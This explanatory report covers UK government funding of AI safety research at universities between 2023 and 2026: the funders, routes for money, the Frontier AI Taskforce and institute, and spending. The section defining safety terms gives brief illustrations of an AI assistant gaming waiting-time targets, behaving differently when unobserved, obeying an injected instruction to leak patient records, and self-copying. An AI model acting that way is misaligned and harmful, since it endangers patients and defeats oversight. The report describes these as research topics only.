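# UK government priorities and university AI safety funding, from the 2023 Frontier AI Taskforce to the AI Opportunities Action Plan

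## Who funds AI safety research at UK universities, and how does the money reach them?

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how people can prevent it. At British universities it happens mostly in computer science departments, with some in psychology, law and philosophy, and much of it depends on outside funding. Charitable foundations and AI companies provide some of this money, and the state provides some through bodies whose priorities ministers can change. Ministers changed those priorities substantially between 2023 and 2025. Safety was at first the government's most prominent AI priority, but by early 2025 growth came first, and the AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute. University researchers did not necessarily notice the full change, because government money passes through a ministry, often a funding agency, usually a competition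 and always a finance office before it reaches them, and it can be delayed or stopped at each stage.

### The bodies that hold the money

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was the ministry in charge for most of the period. Rishi Sunak's government created it in February 2023, and its secretary of state (the "technology secretary") answered to Parliament for all the public funders described below. Andy Burnham abolished it on becoming prime minister in July 2026. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) lists its successors as the Cabinet Office, the culture ministry, and an enlarged business ministry, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).

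The split matters for AI safety because it put the institute and the research funders in different departments. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of government changes* (2026), while science went to BIST. The same fact sheet announced a new "AI Taskforce" at the centre of government, which is separate from the 2023 taskforce. Kanishka Narayan is minister for AI in both departments, according to a House of Commons letter addressed to him, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reported that a new committee of MPs would oversee BIST, leaving the old science committee with an official remit to scrutinise only the Government Office for Science.

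UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the largest funder. A 2017 Act formed it from seven research councils, the business-funding agency Innovate UK, and what is now Research England. DSIT's *UKRI Framework Document* (2025) sets out ministers' powers to appoint its board, approve its strategy, attach conditions to its money and, in serious cases, issue directions. Ministers undertake not to intervene in detail unless the national interest requires it. In practice, they settle the totals and themes, and the councils pick the projects. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) matters most here because it funds most computer science. It takes applications from UK universities and approved research institutes. Innovate UK's competitions, by contrast, are mainly for businesses, and a university usually joins as a company's partner, so an Innovate UK programme for AI can feature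 universities prominently in its publicity while most of its money goes to firms.

UKRI also gives universities money that isn't tied to specific projects. EOSC's *UK Research and Innovation (UKRI)* describes the block grants that Research England awards for research quality. A university can spend these grants on an AI safety lecturer or a chemistry building, and outsiders can't easily tell which, so any count of safety funding omits them.

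ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is much smaller and has more freedom in how it funds research. Parliament set it up to back high-risk research, and its programme directors choose what to fund. Individuals, companies and universities can all apply, including some from abroad. BIST sponsors the agency (McDonald, 2026).

Unlike all of these funders, the AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a ministry. AISI's *About* still places it in DSIT. The institute employs its own researchers, tests AI models before release, and also gives grants. The same page puts its funding at £66 million per financial year and its grants at more than £15 million, but gives no period for the grants figure. Universities and non-profit organisations in the UK and abroad can apply, so the grant money does not necessarily go to British universities.

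### Five routes to a research group

For an open grant, researchers propose their own question in an application, which other academics review. If the application succeeds, the researchers' university receives the money in instalments. UKRI normally pays 80 per cent of what the university calculates as the full cost, and the university finds the rest. AISI's open grants are smaller and quicker. AISI's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, that offers £50,000 to £200,000 a project. AISI sifts short expressions of interest in two to four weeks, spends about two more weeks helping the chosen applicants finish a full proposal, and decides within another four. It then pays monthly in arrears, against milestones, so the university has to cover the costs first.

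UKRI may be moving away from open competition. *Chris McDonald sets out the government's innovation priorities* (Salmon, 2026) reports a speech to vice-chancellors in which McDonald, the science minister, called grant competitions "essentially a value-destroying activity". For part of its portfolio, UKRI plans to run fewer competitions, make larger awards, and give its own staff more discretion over what goes forward. McDonald concluded that government would then have to give clearer direction about priorities. Because AI safety research has depended on being a ministerial priority, this change could either help or hurt its funding.

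Under a contract, the buyer sets the question. For example, AISI might want 300 expert-written chemistry problems to test whether a new model helps people make poisons. A chemistry department bids for the work, delivers the problems and sends an invoice. The price should cover the whole cost, but the buyer may keep the results confidential, which is awkward for young academics who need publications.

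Some government money pays for academics' time, through secondments or part-time posts in government bodies. Chris Summerfield, one of AISI's research directors, also leads a laboratory at Oxford. Such a post can bring an academic's research group ideas, contacts and early knowledge of problems that matter to government. It can also take the group's most senior member away for half the week, and its cost appears in the accounts as AISI payroll.

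Studentships and fellowships also pay for people, but inside the university. A studentship covers a PhD student's fees and living costs, often through a Centre for Doctoral Training, which admits a group of students in one field each year. A fellowship funds an established researcher for several years with little teaching. Neither is necessarily for AI safety research. In autumn 2026, UKRI named 20 Turing AI Fellows, whose subjects ranged from personalised medicine to clean energy and nuclear safety.

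The last form of support is computing time. Experiments on large models need more processors than a department can afford, but researchers can apply for hours on the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers. The government has already paid the hardware suppliers and the host (Bristol, for Isambard-AI), so the research group receives an allocation of computing time instead of cash. The allocation may be worth more than the group's grant, but it cannot be spent on wages. AISI says it has priority access to the same machines.

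### Announced, budgeted, spent, received

An announced sum is what a minister promises, often over several years and sometimes including older promises. A budget is what the Treasury or a ministry allots to a purpose for a given year. Spending is what the funding body has paid out or owes for work done. Money received is what reaches university accounts, and the research group gets less than that because the university keeps a share for buildings and administration.

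Even when everything goes to plan, much less money reaches universities than the government announces. At the 2025 Spending Review, the Treasury exercise that fixes budgets for several years, the government announced £86 billion for research and development over four years. According to UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*, the science ministry's budget was £58.5 billion of this, and UKRI's allocation was £38.6 billion, about 45 per cent of the announced total. Universities get "a large majority" of UKRI's allocation, but it has to cover every subject.

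Governments can also cut budgets after announcing them. The October 2026 Budget cut departments' capital budgets, which include research, by 1 per cent, on top of an earlier 1 per cent cut. Coe (2026), in *The Budget*, estimated that BIST would lose around £1 billion over four years, though the details were still unsettled.

Ministers use "invested" and "spent" loosely. Camrose (2023), in the parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence*, told the Lords that the government had "invested" over £2.5 billion in AI since 2014. Later that year, PublicTechnology quoted another minister, Andrew Griffith, as saying the government had "spent" the same amount over the same period. Camrose then listed doctoral centres, university research hubs, a programme to help businesses adopt AI, supercomputers and £100 million for the safety taskforce. Only the doctoral centres and research hubs were clearly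 university research funding.

An invented example shows how much the four figures can differ. Suppose a minister announces £100 million for AI safety research in April, to last five years. New programmes start slowly, so the first year's budget is £12 million. The ministry allocates £6 million to computers, £3 million to its own research staff and £3 million to grants. The grant competition opens in June. Companies and charities win £600,000, and university groups win £2.4 million for one-year projects that begin on 1 January and together cost £200,000 a month. By 31 March, the end of the government's financial year, the universities have done three months' work, and the ministry records £600,000 as spent with them. Because it pays a month in arrears, it has paid only the claims for January and February, which total £400,000, or 0.4 per cent of the amount announced.

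A newspaper could truthfully report the new programme's funding as £100 million, £12 million, £2.4 million, £600,000 or £400,000, although nobody has lied about the money or cut it. The second year should look much better.

### What the funders mean by safety

The labels on the funds are nearly as slippery as the sums. It helps to hold one AI system fixed and ask what each label would pay a university to find out about it. Say that hospitals adopt an AI assistant that reads patients' notes and suggests who should see a doctor first. (The projects that follow are illustrations.)

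"Responsible AI" is the research councils' term and the broadest one, covering fairness, accountability, trust, safety and social effects. Researchers on a responsible AI project might check whether the assistant ranks patients who speak little English below others who are just as ill, and ask who is accountable if it does.

Alignment researchers study whether an AI system does what people intend and remains under their oversight. Here a team might train the assistant to reduce waiting times, then test whether it has learned to mark sick patients as less urgent, which would improve the figures but harm the patients. A harder test is to check whether the assistant behaves differently when it can tell that nobody is checking.

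Systemic AI safety research focuses on whatever depends on an AI model rather than on the model itself. AISI's systemic AI safety grants programme funded research into how AI systems interact with their social, economic and technical surroundings, in places such as financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. Researchers might study, for example, what happens to a region's emergency care when an AI assistant used by forty of its hospitals fails.

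AI security covers two kinds of work that people easily confuse. The first is protecting AI systems from attackers. For example, a project might test whether an instruction hidden in a referral letter can make a hospital's AI assistant release other patients' records. The second is protecting the public from attackers who use AI, where a project might measure how much a model helps a beginner break into the hospital's network.

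AI safety is the loosest term, because funders sometimes use it for all of the above and sometimes only for work on severe harms from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A typical project in the narrow sense would test the model underlying the assistant for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself to other computers, before its release.

Much of this work fits more than one label. The hidden instruction in the referral letter is both a security problem and an alignment problem, because the assistant ends up serving the wrong person. AISI's name mentions only security, but the research areas it lists include alignment, control of misbehaving systems, cyber misuse and societal resilience, and its Challenge Fund invited proposals on "safe and secure" AI. Its new name is therefore weak evidence that its research topics have changed. Fairness is central to responsible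 AI but is not among the seven areas AISI gives as examples. A total for responsible AI therefore overstates what went to safety in the narrow sense, and alignment research may be only a small part of that narrower amount.

### Main events, March 2023 to December 2026

The action plan came a month before the institute was renamed, though the two are often described as one event. At the start of the period, Rishi Sunak was prime minister and Michelle Donelan was technology secretary, with Chloe Smith standing in for her from April to July 2023.

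- March 2023: the government confirms new money for AI doctoral centres and university research hubs.
- April 2023: Sunak's government announces the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million.
- June 2023: UKRI announces Responsible AI UK, a university-led programme.
- September 2023: the taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- 1–2 November 2023: Sunak hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute.
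- February 2024: UKRI names nine AI research hubs.
- May 2024: the institute announces its systemic AI safety grants at the Seoul summit.
- 5 July 2024: Keir Starmer becomes prime minister after Labour's election win; Peter Kyle becomes technology secretary.
- August 2024: the new government shelves £1.3 billion of computing plans, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh.
- October 2024: the Budget raises DSIT's research budget by 8.5 per cent in real terms, by Kyle's account in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024).
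- 13 January 2025: the government publishes the AI Opportunities Action Plan, 50 recommendations by Matt Clifford.
- 14 February 2025: Kyle renames the institute the AI Security Institute.
- 5 March 2025: AISI opens its Challenge Fund.
- June 2025: the Spending Review sets research budgets to 2029–30.
- July 2025: AISI launches the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research.
- 5 September 2025: Liz Kendall replaces Kyle as technology secretary.
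- 17 December 2025: UKRI publishes its allocations for the next four years.
- June 2026: AI labs at Oxford and UCL receive £60 million, as Saran (2026) reported in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*.
- July 2026: Burnham becomes prime minister and abolishes DSIT; Kendall leaves, the post of technology secretary ends, and Jonathan Reynolds takes on science with business, as Jones (2026) reported in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*.
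- 6 September 2026: Clifford resigns as chair of ARIA, agreeing to stay until 6 November.
- 12 October 2026: the government sets out new protections in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), and the AI minister gives a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026).
- 24 October 2026: the chancellor, John Healey, promises AISI an additional £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).
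- 28 October 2026: Healey's Budget cuts departments' capital budgets again.
- 30 November 2026: AISI publishes its directors' message to Burnham, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

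## How did safety become the government's stated priority in 2023?

In the first months of 2023, ministers talked about AI mainly as something Britain should build, use and profit from. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the white paper (a formal statement of policy plans) that Donelan published on 29 March, promised to make the country "the best place in the world to build, test and use AI technology". The government would pass no new AI law at first and create no AI regulator. Existing regulators would apply five principles in their own sectors, the first being "safety, security and robustness".

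The white paper presented safety largely as a way to help adoption. Donelan argued that households, businesses and public services would not trust AI, and would hesitate to use it, unless the government dealt with its risks. In a passage about a new central unit for monitoring AI, ministers listed existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) among the "high impact but low probability" risks. They added that a pro-innovation approach meant "tolerating a certain degree of risk". They also called alignment "an important area of research" and said government would need to work closely with alignment researchers, but they committed no money to it. Donelan's foreword listed new funding of £900 million for computing, £110 million for an AI Tech Missions Fund and £8 million for a talent network, alongside £117 million of existing money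 for PhDs, none of it labelled as safety funding.

### A taskforce to "build and adopt"

The government first mentioned a Foundation Model Taskforce in March 2023, in an update to its foreign and defence strategy. Foundation models are AI systems trained on huge amounts of data and usable for many tasks, and the best known are those behind ChatGPT. The government announced the taskforce's funding on 24 April in a press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, whose full headline included the aim of helping the UK "build and adopt next generation of safe AI". Sunak wanted the taskforce to work like the Covid Vaccine Taskforce, with an expert chair and direct access to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

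Ministers asked the taskforce to build "sovereign" national capability in foundation models, get the models into public services, and make them safer and more reliable. They expected the first public-service pilots within six months. They said the £100 million would go into "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement" and did not mention grants to universities.

The Next Web's *UK splashes £100M on designated AI taskforce* (2023) reasonably presented the April plan as a way to improve the country's sovereignty and competitiveness. But Donelan also described safety and reliability as "the greatest capability we can develop" and said the taskforce would prioritise them. Safety was therefore part of the plan from the start, alongside a procurement-style description of the spending.

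### From foundation models to frontier risk

The balance began to change on 18 June, when the government appointed Ian Hogarth chair of the taskforce. Hogarth was a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* made safety research "a key focus" for the coming months, ahead of a global AI safety summit that Sunak would host in the autumn. Ministers no longer mentioned the pilots or the procurement, though Sunak still spoke of growth and better public services, and the taskforce still had to build national capability.

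Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak in preparing the summit and later wrote the action plan, explained the government's focus on safety to MPs in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He said AI systems were already surprising the people who made them. OpenAI's GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected companies to release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times that investment behind them. Nobody, including the companies, could predict what those models would be able to do. Ministers also wanted Britain to keep leading the international conversation on governing AI, as they had written in the white paper.

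On 7 September the Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) described its mission as building "an AI research team that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". The new name was narrower, because only a handful of companies were building frontier models, while "foundation model" describes how a system is made and covers even a modest model that a hospital might adapt to draft its letters. The report mentioned universities mainly as a source of people. Yarin Gal of Oxford was joining as research director while keeping a university post, and David Krueger of Cambridge was helping to plan the research.

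Officially, the taskforce still had all its responsibilities. In a written statement of 19 September, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, ministers said its teams would still "strengthen UK AI capability and deliver public sector use cases". A week earlier, at the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, Baroness Harding had asked Hogarth whether the taskforce was concentrating on risks rather than opportunities (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Hogarth said it was not. He called it "a sequencing challenge" and said the risks to national security came first. The taskforce then had seven weeks left to turn to its other work.

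Hogarth's answer also shows that much of what was called "safety" was already security. The worries he named were cyberattacks and biological attacks, and the advisory board included the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who appeared at the same hearing, wondered aloud why the Ministry of Defence wasn't doing the work.

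### The Bletchley summit

Sunak held the summit on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined almost a year later. Clifford told MPs that the organisers had to keep the text "relatively high-level" to get so many governments to agree.

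The Bletchley Declaration began with AI's benefits and its risks in everyday areas such as housing, employment and health, and listed fairness, bias and privacy among the matters that needed attention. It then warned that frontier AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". This harm might come from misuse or from problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", and the signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said that companies building the most powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility to test them.

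The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety", but did not say who would pay for it. The more concrete result was a "State of the Science" report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and written by a group of academics. The report would give those academics influence, but its purpose was to summarise existing research, not to fund more. In a separate session without China, nine companies agreed that governments could test their next models for the most extreme risks before release.

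UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the ministers' account of the summit to Parliament, mentioned some money for universities as part of £118 million for AI skills, which covered postgraduate research centres, scholarships and a visa scheme. Ministers listed the £118 million under "AI for Good", next to a fund for life sciences, rather than under the summit's objective on safety research.

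The event cost the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology £27.7 million in the 2023–24 financial year, according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. That is more than a quarter of the taskforce's initial £100 million, although the department did not say which budget the money came from.

### The taskforce becomes an institute

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on the summit's second day. Sunak had announced the change on 26 October, as Donelan told the Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023). Hogarth stayed as chair, the research team and advisory board moved to the institute, and the government said the new body would be permanent.

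The institute took over only the safety work. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that the other two jobs from April, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening national capability, stayed in DSIT as policy functions. Both had moved down the list in June, and the taskforce left them out of its own account of its mission in September.

In its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government gave the institute three functions:

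- to develop and run evaluations of advanced AI systems, testing for dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards and effects on society;
- to drive foundational AI safety research, partly through exploratory projects and partly by bringing outside researchers together;
- to help information pass between the institute and governments, companies, academics and the public.

University researchers had little grant funding to apply for. The government promised partnerships with "leading academics" but set aside no share of the budget for them. It said the AI Safety Institute would focus on research that universities and companies could not or did not do. University leaders were still pleased. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Mary Ryan of Imperial College London predicted "a critical role" for universities.

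The government defined AI safety broadly, as understanding, preventing and reducing harms from AI. These harms could be deliberate or accidental, and could affect one person or the whole world. The government also wrote that "both AI safety and security are in scope", fifteen months before it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

The funding pledge was more cautious than the speeches. The government promised "a continuation of the Taskforce's 2024 to 2025 funding as an annual amount" until the end of the decade, subject to the institute "demonstrating the continued requirement for that level of public funds". Ministers did not say who would judge whether it had done so, or how.

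They also did not put a figure on the pledge. Camrose, the minister for AI, gave one in evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 28 November. Harding had understood the budget to be £100 million a year, but Camrose thought it was "about £65 million a year", or £400 million in total. That fits a promise covering the six financial years from 2024–25 to 2029–30, which would come to £390 million at £65 million a year.

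The promise had other weaknesses besides the stated condition. Ministers fixed the annual amount without promising to raise it with inflation. They also planned to pay it from the government's research and development budget, so it would count towards the same total as the research councils' grants. Five of the six years would begin after Sunak had left office. The promise has nevertheless held up well in cash terms, as AISI now puts its annual funding at £66 million.

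### A change of emphasis, or of substance?

At the November hearing, Baroness Stowell, the committee's chair, suggested to Camrose that the government had changed its approach during the year, from the white paper's focus on opportunity to talk of safety and risk once the taskforce was set up. Camrose first replied that the choice between safety and innovation was a false one, because people would not adopt AI that they could not trust. Stowell accepted that, but asked again whether the emphasis had shifted to "safety first".

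Camrose acknowledged that the tone of the white paper, "if not the substance", had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety. He said the government had since put so much effort into the taskforce, the institute and the summit that it had necessarily talked mostly about safety. He wished ministers could give innovation and safety equal weight when they spoke.

This is right about the white paper, where safety was the first of the regulatory principles, but it understates how the taskforce changed. In April ministers had said its money would go into infrastructure and public procurement. In September Hogarth told the same committee that it was going mainly on hiring AI researchers. The government had changed what it was buying as well as how it spoke.

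### Did frontier risk crowd out present harms?

Many of the government's critics thought it had picked the wrong risks. Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations wrote to Sunak calling it "a missed opportunity". The campaign group Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Connected by Data, 2023) sets out their case that a few corporations were helping to shape the rules while the workers and communities most affected had been left on the margins. In the letter, which UNI Global Union quotes, the signatories describe the summit as overly focused on remote existential risks when, for millions of people, the harms of AI "are felt in the here and now". Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress gave the example of AI systems that help decide who gets hired and fired.

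Harding had raised a similar objection in September, pointing out that the taskforce's advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth asked for patience because the taskforce was eleven weeks old, and cited Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP, as a board member from outside AI and national security.

The government replied that it had not chosen between the two kinds of risk. Clifford told MPs that unacceptable bias in an AI system was itself a safety risk, and rejected the division into short-term and long-term dangers. The summit had included sessions on discrimination, election interference and misinformation. Ministers told Parliament that the participants considered work on frontier risks "not mutually exclusive" with work on existing harms. The institute's planned tests covered biased outputs, privacy and psychological effects. They were to build on existing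 work, including Responsible AI UK, the university programme UKRI had announced in June.

That answer describes the institute's remit well but is less convincing about its priorities, because an organisation can have bias in its remit and still spend nearly all its time on bioweapons. To test this, Harding asked for the budget of DSIT's separate central AI risk function, which looked at all AI risks and not just those from frontier models, to compare with the institute's £400 million. Lizzie Greenhalgh, the official responsible for AI regulation, did not know the figure and offered to write to the committee. The charge of crowding out looks weaker for university research, since the research councils were starting to fund responsible AI work in the same year.

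The committee partly agreed with the critics in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), published on 2 February. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the peers found that the government had become too focused on "a narrow view of AI safety". Like the campaigners, they wanted more attention to near-term risks. But they also wanted ministers to do more to promote AI's opportunities, because they feared Britain would fall behind its competitors and come to depend on foreign technology companies. On that point, they were asking the government to return to something like its position of March 2023.

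## How was the taskforce's £100 million spent, and what reached universities?

The £100 million that ministers announced in April 2023 soon becomes hard to trace. The taskforce began by hiring AI researchers into the civil service. It also took on a few academics, some of them part-time, and named fourteen outside organisations it worked with, none of them a university. Bristol got a supercomputer during this period, but apparently from another budget. Ministers announced the first grants for outside researchers thirteen months after announcing the taskforce, which by then had become the AI Safety Institute.

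Hogarth gave no figures for the taskforce's spending in his four progress reports. DSIT gave no total for the taskforce or the institute in the two budget memoranda it sent Parliament for 2024–25. The available figures are a few smaller sums, most of them transfers between budgets.

### No accounts of its own

The Frontier AI Taskforce said in its first progress report that its spending would be included in the annual accounts of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), under the usual Treasury controls. DSIT spent £13.1 billion in 2023–24. The taskforce's £100 million would have been less than 1 per cent of that, even if it had all been spent that year.

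The spending summary in DSIT's *Annual report and accounts 2023–24* (2024) divides the ministry's own spending among a few broad headings, with no separate line for the taskforce. The institute's money for 2024–25 came under "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media sectors", along with cyber security and digital infrastructure. DSIT spent £226.7 million under that heading in 2023–24.

Some of the £100 million was not new government money. DSIT (2024) told Parliament that other departments had transferred money to it to support the April 2023 announcement, but did not name them or say how much each had given. For 2024–25, it recorded a £6.5 million rise in the capital that "several departments" were contributing to the institute, which is a change from the previous year's budget rather than the total contribution.

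Later in 2024–25, DSIT moved £4.9 million of the institute's money from administration to capital (DSIT, 2025). Capital budgets include research, so the institute may not have spent the money on computers. DSIT also moved £16.2 million into its administration budget for the institute and the National Cyber Security Programme, without saying how much was for each. Both transfers reclassified money DSIT already had, so adding them to the £6.5 million would not give a meaningful total.

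The period that the £100 million covered is uncertain. Ministers called it "initial" or "start-up" funding and gave no end date. Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in September 2023 that it was an investment "over five years". That is hard to reconcile with the government's later pledge to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding, which Camrose put at about £65 million a year.

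Camrose's figure allows a guess at the taskforce's first-year budget. If the original £100 million was meant for 2023–24 and 2024–25, and £65 million of it was for the second year, about £35 million was left for the first. The Bletchley summit cost DSIT £27.7 million in 2023–24, which would be most of that £35 million if it came from the taskforce's budget. If DSIT used other money, the taskforce may have had trouble spending its budget at all.

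These documents therefore don't show that anyone ever spent the £100 million as a distinct sum. The figure may have stopped being useful, because by November 2023 ministers were talking about an annual budget for a permanent institute and had little reason to keep a running total for the old announcement. Late that year Donelan told MPs, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that Britain was "investing more than any other nation in AI safety". She may well have been right, but ministers used the word "investing" loosely.

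### Ten researchers by September

The best evidence on how the taskforce used its money is Hogarth's testimony to the Lords committee on 12 September 2023. When Baroness Harding asked how he intended to spend it, he said "primarily on recruiting expert AI researchers into government". He had ten such researchers at the time, and Harding observed that £100 million would pay for quite a lot of them.

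Baroness Stowell, the chair, later returned to the point and said she assumed that not all of the money was going on salaries. Hogarth replied that he was describing only the spending so far. That spending must have been small. If each researcher cost £200,000 a year including pension and overheads, a generous guess for the civil service, ten would have cost about £420,000 over the taskforce's first eleven weeks. Thirty would cost £6 million over a full year. The taskforce also employed ordinary civil servants, but Hogarth was unpaid.

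He measured progress mostly by his researchers' total years of experience with frontier AI. The figures below come from the progress reports, except the September headcount, which he gave to the Lords.

| Date | Researchers | Combined years of experience | Partner organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 | none named |
| September 2023 | 10 | over 50 | 4, with 2 more in discussion |
| October 2023 | not given | 150 | 11 |
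| February 2024 | 23 | 168 | over 20 |
| May 2024 | over 30 | not given | not given |

The one researcher in June was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD in April to advise Donelan. In an undated parliamentary answer, given while the body was still called the Frontier AI Taskforce, DSIT put the number at 14. Growth by Hogarth's preferred measure was very fast up to the summit and then slowed, partly because some early recruits left. In the third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) set a target of 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) gave the team's size as "over 30" in May. In its accounts for 2025–26, DSIT reported more than 100 technical staff.

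Hiring was slow because the taskforce was competing with companies that, according to Hogarth, offered ten times the pay. He could not match that and relied on people wanting to do the work, so a larger budget would not necessarily have led to a larger team.

The taskforce's spending on computing is harder to establish. It worked with the data science team at 10 Downing Street to get its researchers the processors they needed, but neither body said how much this cost. The taskforce did avoid the largest expense in AI, building frontier models. Whatever ministers had meant in April by "sovereign" capability, by September Camrose was telling the Lords that the taskforce was "not competing with the labs in building frontier AI models". Building a single model like GPT-4 would have used up much of its money.

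### Fourteen named partners

The taskforce also bought in or borrowed outside expertise. It announced partnerships with four organisations in September 2023, and by 30 October it had eleven partners, which it named in its second progress report. They were four companies (Advai, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific and Trail of Bits) and seven non-profits (Apollo Research, ARC Evals, the Center for AI Safety, the Collective Intelligence Project, OpenMined, RAND and Redwood Research).

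In February 2024 Hogarth wrote that the network had doubled to more than 20 organisations. He named three of the new ones, the companies Fuzzy Labs and Pattern Labs and the non-profit FutureHouse. That brings the named partners to six companies and eight non-profits, with no universities among them. At least seven others were not named, and some may have been universities.

The partners' work suggests why the taskforce looked outside universities first. The taskforce wanted people who could test a frontier model within weeks, and in 2023 few academics had been given access to an unreleased one. ARC Evals had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, to see whether they could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Trail of Bits was a cybersecurity firm, and its project leader, Heidy Khlaaf, had led the safety evaluation of an OpenAI coding model. Apollo Research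 specialised in checking whether models behave deceptively.

The taskforce did not necessarily pay the organisations it called partners. Its progress reports give no contract values, and at least one partnership, with the Collective Intelligence Project, consisted of the project's two founders joining the taskforce on secondment. The reports also mention no contract with any university department. Procurement records may show smaller contracts, but Hogarth named partners freely and would probably have said so if a university had been a major supplier.

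### The academics who joined

Universities got posts at the taskforce for three of their academics. Yarin Gal remained an associate professor at Oxford while serving as research director. David Krueger, a Cambridge alignment researcher, had helped to plan the research programme. By February 2024, after what Hogarth called "a brilliant six months", he was returning to academia and to advocacy on AI safety. Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, arrived that month to lead the work on AI's effects on society.

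Hogarth did not say whether DSIT paid the universities for any of this time. If it did, the payments probably just covered the hours they had lost and left their research groups no better off financially.

These posts also went to very few people. All three academics came from Oxford or Cambridge, though Lawrence, himself at Cambridge, told the Lords about the "outstanding groups" at Edinburgh. The taskforce worked with universities and also recruited from them, which gave departments a useful contact in Whitehall but left them with posts to fill. Hogarth described part of his job as persuading researchers to leave "great academic institutions" or AI companies for government.

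In May 2024 the institute released Inspect, its software for testing AI models, which anyone could download and use for free. This could save a university group with little money months of programming, but the group would still have to pay salaries and find the computing power to run the tests.

### Who paid for Isambard-AI?

Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, was the largest university resource that Hogarth counted among the taskforce's achievements. In the second progress report, he wrote that the taskforce had "supported" DSIT and Bristol in establishing it. He expected its thousands of specialised processors to narrow the gap in computing power with the companies, and the taskforce's own staff to use it.

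DSIT appears to have paid for the Bristol machine from its wider budget, not with the taskforce's money. In an April 2023 press release, the UK government described the taskforce's money as coming "on top of" £900 million for computing. In its memorandum for 2024–25, DSIT listed support for the AI Research Resource at Bristol among the commitments it had absorbed within existing budget limits. It listed the taskforce's money separately, as a transfer from other departments.

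Hogarth's "support" may therefore have meant advice, or pressure on decision-makers. The taskforce could still have contributed a small amount in 2023–24, since the memorandum covers only the following year, but nothing suggests it contributed a large one.

"Absorbed" means that DSIT received no extra money that year for its support to Bristol and had to fund it from its existing budget. In autumn 2024 DSIT gave up £539 million of its budget for the year. Among the reasons, it listed lower requirements for the wider computing programme, the AI Research Resource, along with ARIA, European research programmes and rural broadband. It did not say how much of the total came from computing.

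The ministry launched Isambard-AI in July 2025, more than two years after the taskforce's announcement. It helps academics who work on AI safety, but they share it with the institute and with researchers who use AI in fields from drug design to weather forecasting.

### Thirteen months to the first grants

In his first three progress reports, Hogarth invited researchers to apply for jobs and organisations to propose partnerships, but did not mention grants. In the fourth, he hinted at a new programme to make society more resilient to AI's risks, which Donelan announced at the Seoul summit later that week.

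She did so on 22 May 2024, according to Carter's *UK Putting £8.5M Into Research That Helps Protect Society From AI Risks*. The institute would give up to £8.5 million to researchers studying how to protect society from dangers such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research* gives the same figure. The systemic AI safety programme seems to have been the first money from the taskforce or its successor that academics could compete for with their own ideas. It came nearly thirteen months after the April 2023 announcement.

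Academics who hoped for a share of the £100 million announced in April 2023 waited more than fourteen months for the competition to open. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*, which covered the launch, called Donelan the "then" secretary, so the competition must have opened after she left office in July 2024. The first phase was worth £4 million, for around 20 projects, or about £200,000 each. Companies could also take part, because Innovate UK was helping to run the scheme with EPSRC.

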